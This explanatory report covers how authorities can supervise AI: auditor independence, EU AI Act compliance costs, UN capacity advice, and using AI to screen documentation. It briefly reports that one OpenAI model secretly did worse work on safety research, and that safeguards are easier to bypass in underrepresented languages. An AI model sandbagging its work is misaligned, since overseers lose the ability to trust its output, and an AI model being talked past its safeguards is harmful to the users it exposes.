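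Private audit firms can pay salaries that governments cannot, and they can add staff without waiting for a budget vote. Private audits would also improve on present practice, since the UN's scientific panel on AI found in July 2026 that developers still run many safety assessments themselves (reported in The Next Web, 2026).

The main objection comes from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with checks of very different quality. An assessor might agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the greatest danger, then issue a favourable report that customers take as approval of the whole system. It might even have helped design the controls it is judging.

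Desai's argument is sound, even though Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and strict entry rules would keep out some of its competitors. Another practitioner, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), warns that without rules careless auditors will undercut careful ones. If a thorough audit costs $2 million and a superficial one $300,000, and both satisfy the accord, a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted by the cheaper one.

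Desai proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of business ties and an independent check on the auditors' quality. An authority could go further and choose the auditor itself, while the company pays. It would still need some experts of its own. The five-person team in the example could repeat ten audits a year, and all auditors would have a reason to work carefully if they did not know which audits the team would pick.

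The European Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf, so the testers answer to the authority rather than to the developer. Neither this arrangement nor the American agreement covers products such as hiring tools, which their providers assess themselves.

### The case for lighter duties

The third answer is to give authorities less to supervise. Its supporters see the cost to companies as the larger problem. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), from a group of European entrepreneurs and scientists, argues that the continent is competing "with a fraction of the capital, compute, and scaling capacity" of its rivals, and lists "Simplification over Suffocation" as the first of its five priorities. Uuk reports that the American government similarly opposes international AI regulation because it expects such rules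 to slow innovation. The EU accepted part of the argument when it postponed the high-risk duties.

The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The estimate predates the final law and does not include a live data feed to an authority, which Zandermann's plan would add.

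Fixed costs are a greater burden for small companies. If monitoring a credit model cost €60,000 a year, it would take 0.06% of revenue at a firm with €100 million in revenue and 6% at a firm with €1 million. Larger lenders also benefit more. In the lending example, approvals for group B fell by 11 percentage points. For a lender with 10,000 applicants from that group each year, finding the problem six months earlier would affect about 550 decisions, at a cost of roughly €110 each. For a lender with only 200, it would affect 11 decisions, at about €5,500 each. The smaller lender would also have too little data for a reliable alarm.

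These figures support the critics on small providers. Requiring continuous supervision of every high-risk system would be poor value, and authorities could not process the data. But the figures do not justify dropping the duty for large lenders, because their customers would then be harmed by errors that nobody looks for.

Civil society groups reject the wider push to simplify the Act. In Open Future's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), more than 50 organisations and experts warned that simplifying it would weaken accountability and protections for fundamental rights. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* later appealed again for the law to be safeguarded. Virkkunen has replied on economic grounds that regulation can create the trust innovation depends on. Neither side has good measurements yet, since companies have not had to comply with the high-risk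 duties and nobody has been able to count the harm those duties prevent.

Cutting companies' duties can also create work for officials. If losing the compulsory template for monitoring plans added two days to each of the 46 document reviews, the team would spend another 92 days a year on them, more than a full review takes. A simpler rule would help both companies and officials only if it still gave authorities the information they need in a form they can compare.

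### The UN panel's advice for countries with few resources

Many countries cannot hire 160 specialists and have no major AI company headquartered within reach. The United Nations and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026 to address the gap between the risks of AI and these countries' ability to respond. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) sets out the summit's aims. Shortly before the summit, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on building capacity.

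The brief mainly argues that a country can build AI capacity without developing frontier models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) lists three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building new ones. All three require investment in data, computing power, skills and institutions. The panel found that data and the rules for managing them have the highest value for reuse but currently attract the least investment.

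UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* mostly concerns how countries can benefit from AI, but one recommendation is directly useful to supervisors. According to the brief, AI systems often perform much worse in underrepresented languages, and in some of them users can get around safety protections more easily. A medical chatbot that passed its tests in English or French could therefore be dangerous in a language spoken mainly in Gabon. The panel suggests that countries can check this themselves using test questions developed with native speakers.

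Such a test need not cost much. If nurses write 200 questions at ten minutes each, and two of them grade every answer at five minutes per grade, the work takes about 67 hours, less than two weeks for one person. The authority could reuse the questions after each update and share them with a neighbouring country where people speak the same language, as long as it kept them from developers who might train their models on them. The test would not let the authority examine a model's internals or force a foreign company to correct the fault, but the authority could warn hospitals and stop public clinics from buying the product.

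The brief also cautions against judging capacity by training numbers alone. This applies to the 700 civil servants UNESCO trained as much as to any national programme.

### Whether AI can extend an authority's reach

UNESCO's volume expresses hope that supervisory technology will allow real-time monitoring and secure data exchange with developers. A more modest use is to let an AI tool read documents and help officials decide where to look first.

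Suppose an authority receives 200 documentation files in a year, 20 of which have serious gaps, and has time to read 46. If it chose files at random, it would expect to find about five of the bad ones. Now suppose a tool flags 16 of the 20 bad files and wrongly flags 18 of the 180 good ones. Officials could read all 34 flagged files and still have time for 12 others. They would find at least 16 bad files, more than three times as many as they would expect to find by choosing at random. Reading the 12 unflagged files would also give them some chance of discovering a type of gap that the tool always misses.

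These error rates are assumptions, and an authority would have to measure them on files its own staff had already checked. It should also expect the rates to drift. Once providers know that the authority uses a tool to read their documentation, some will write it to satisfy the tool, which will then catch a smaller share of bad files.

Dependence on supervised companies is a more serious risk. The strongest models come from a few developers, which the AI Office has to police. If it used a company's model to analyse that company's answers, it could not easily rule out errors in the company's favour. Its questions might also reveal what it was investigating, and the company could change the model or raise the price at any time. OpenAI found that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research, so a supervisor cannot assume that an AI assistant is working as well as it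 can, even when the developer wants it to.

Authorities can reduce this dependence by running an openly available model on computers they control. Xinhua reports that the UN panel found countries can adapt such models at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully selected local data. An open model may be less capable than the best commercial ones, but for sorting documents that matters less than being able to keep a fixed version, test it thoroughly and hide the questions from the companies under investigation. If an authority needs a commercial model, it could give the same files to tools from two competing developers and have officials examine every disagreement. Either way, an official would have to check each fault against the original documents before acting on it, because a company that challenged the decision in court would be entitled to see the evidence.
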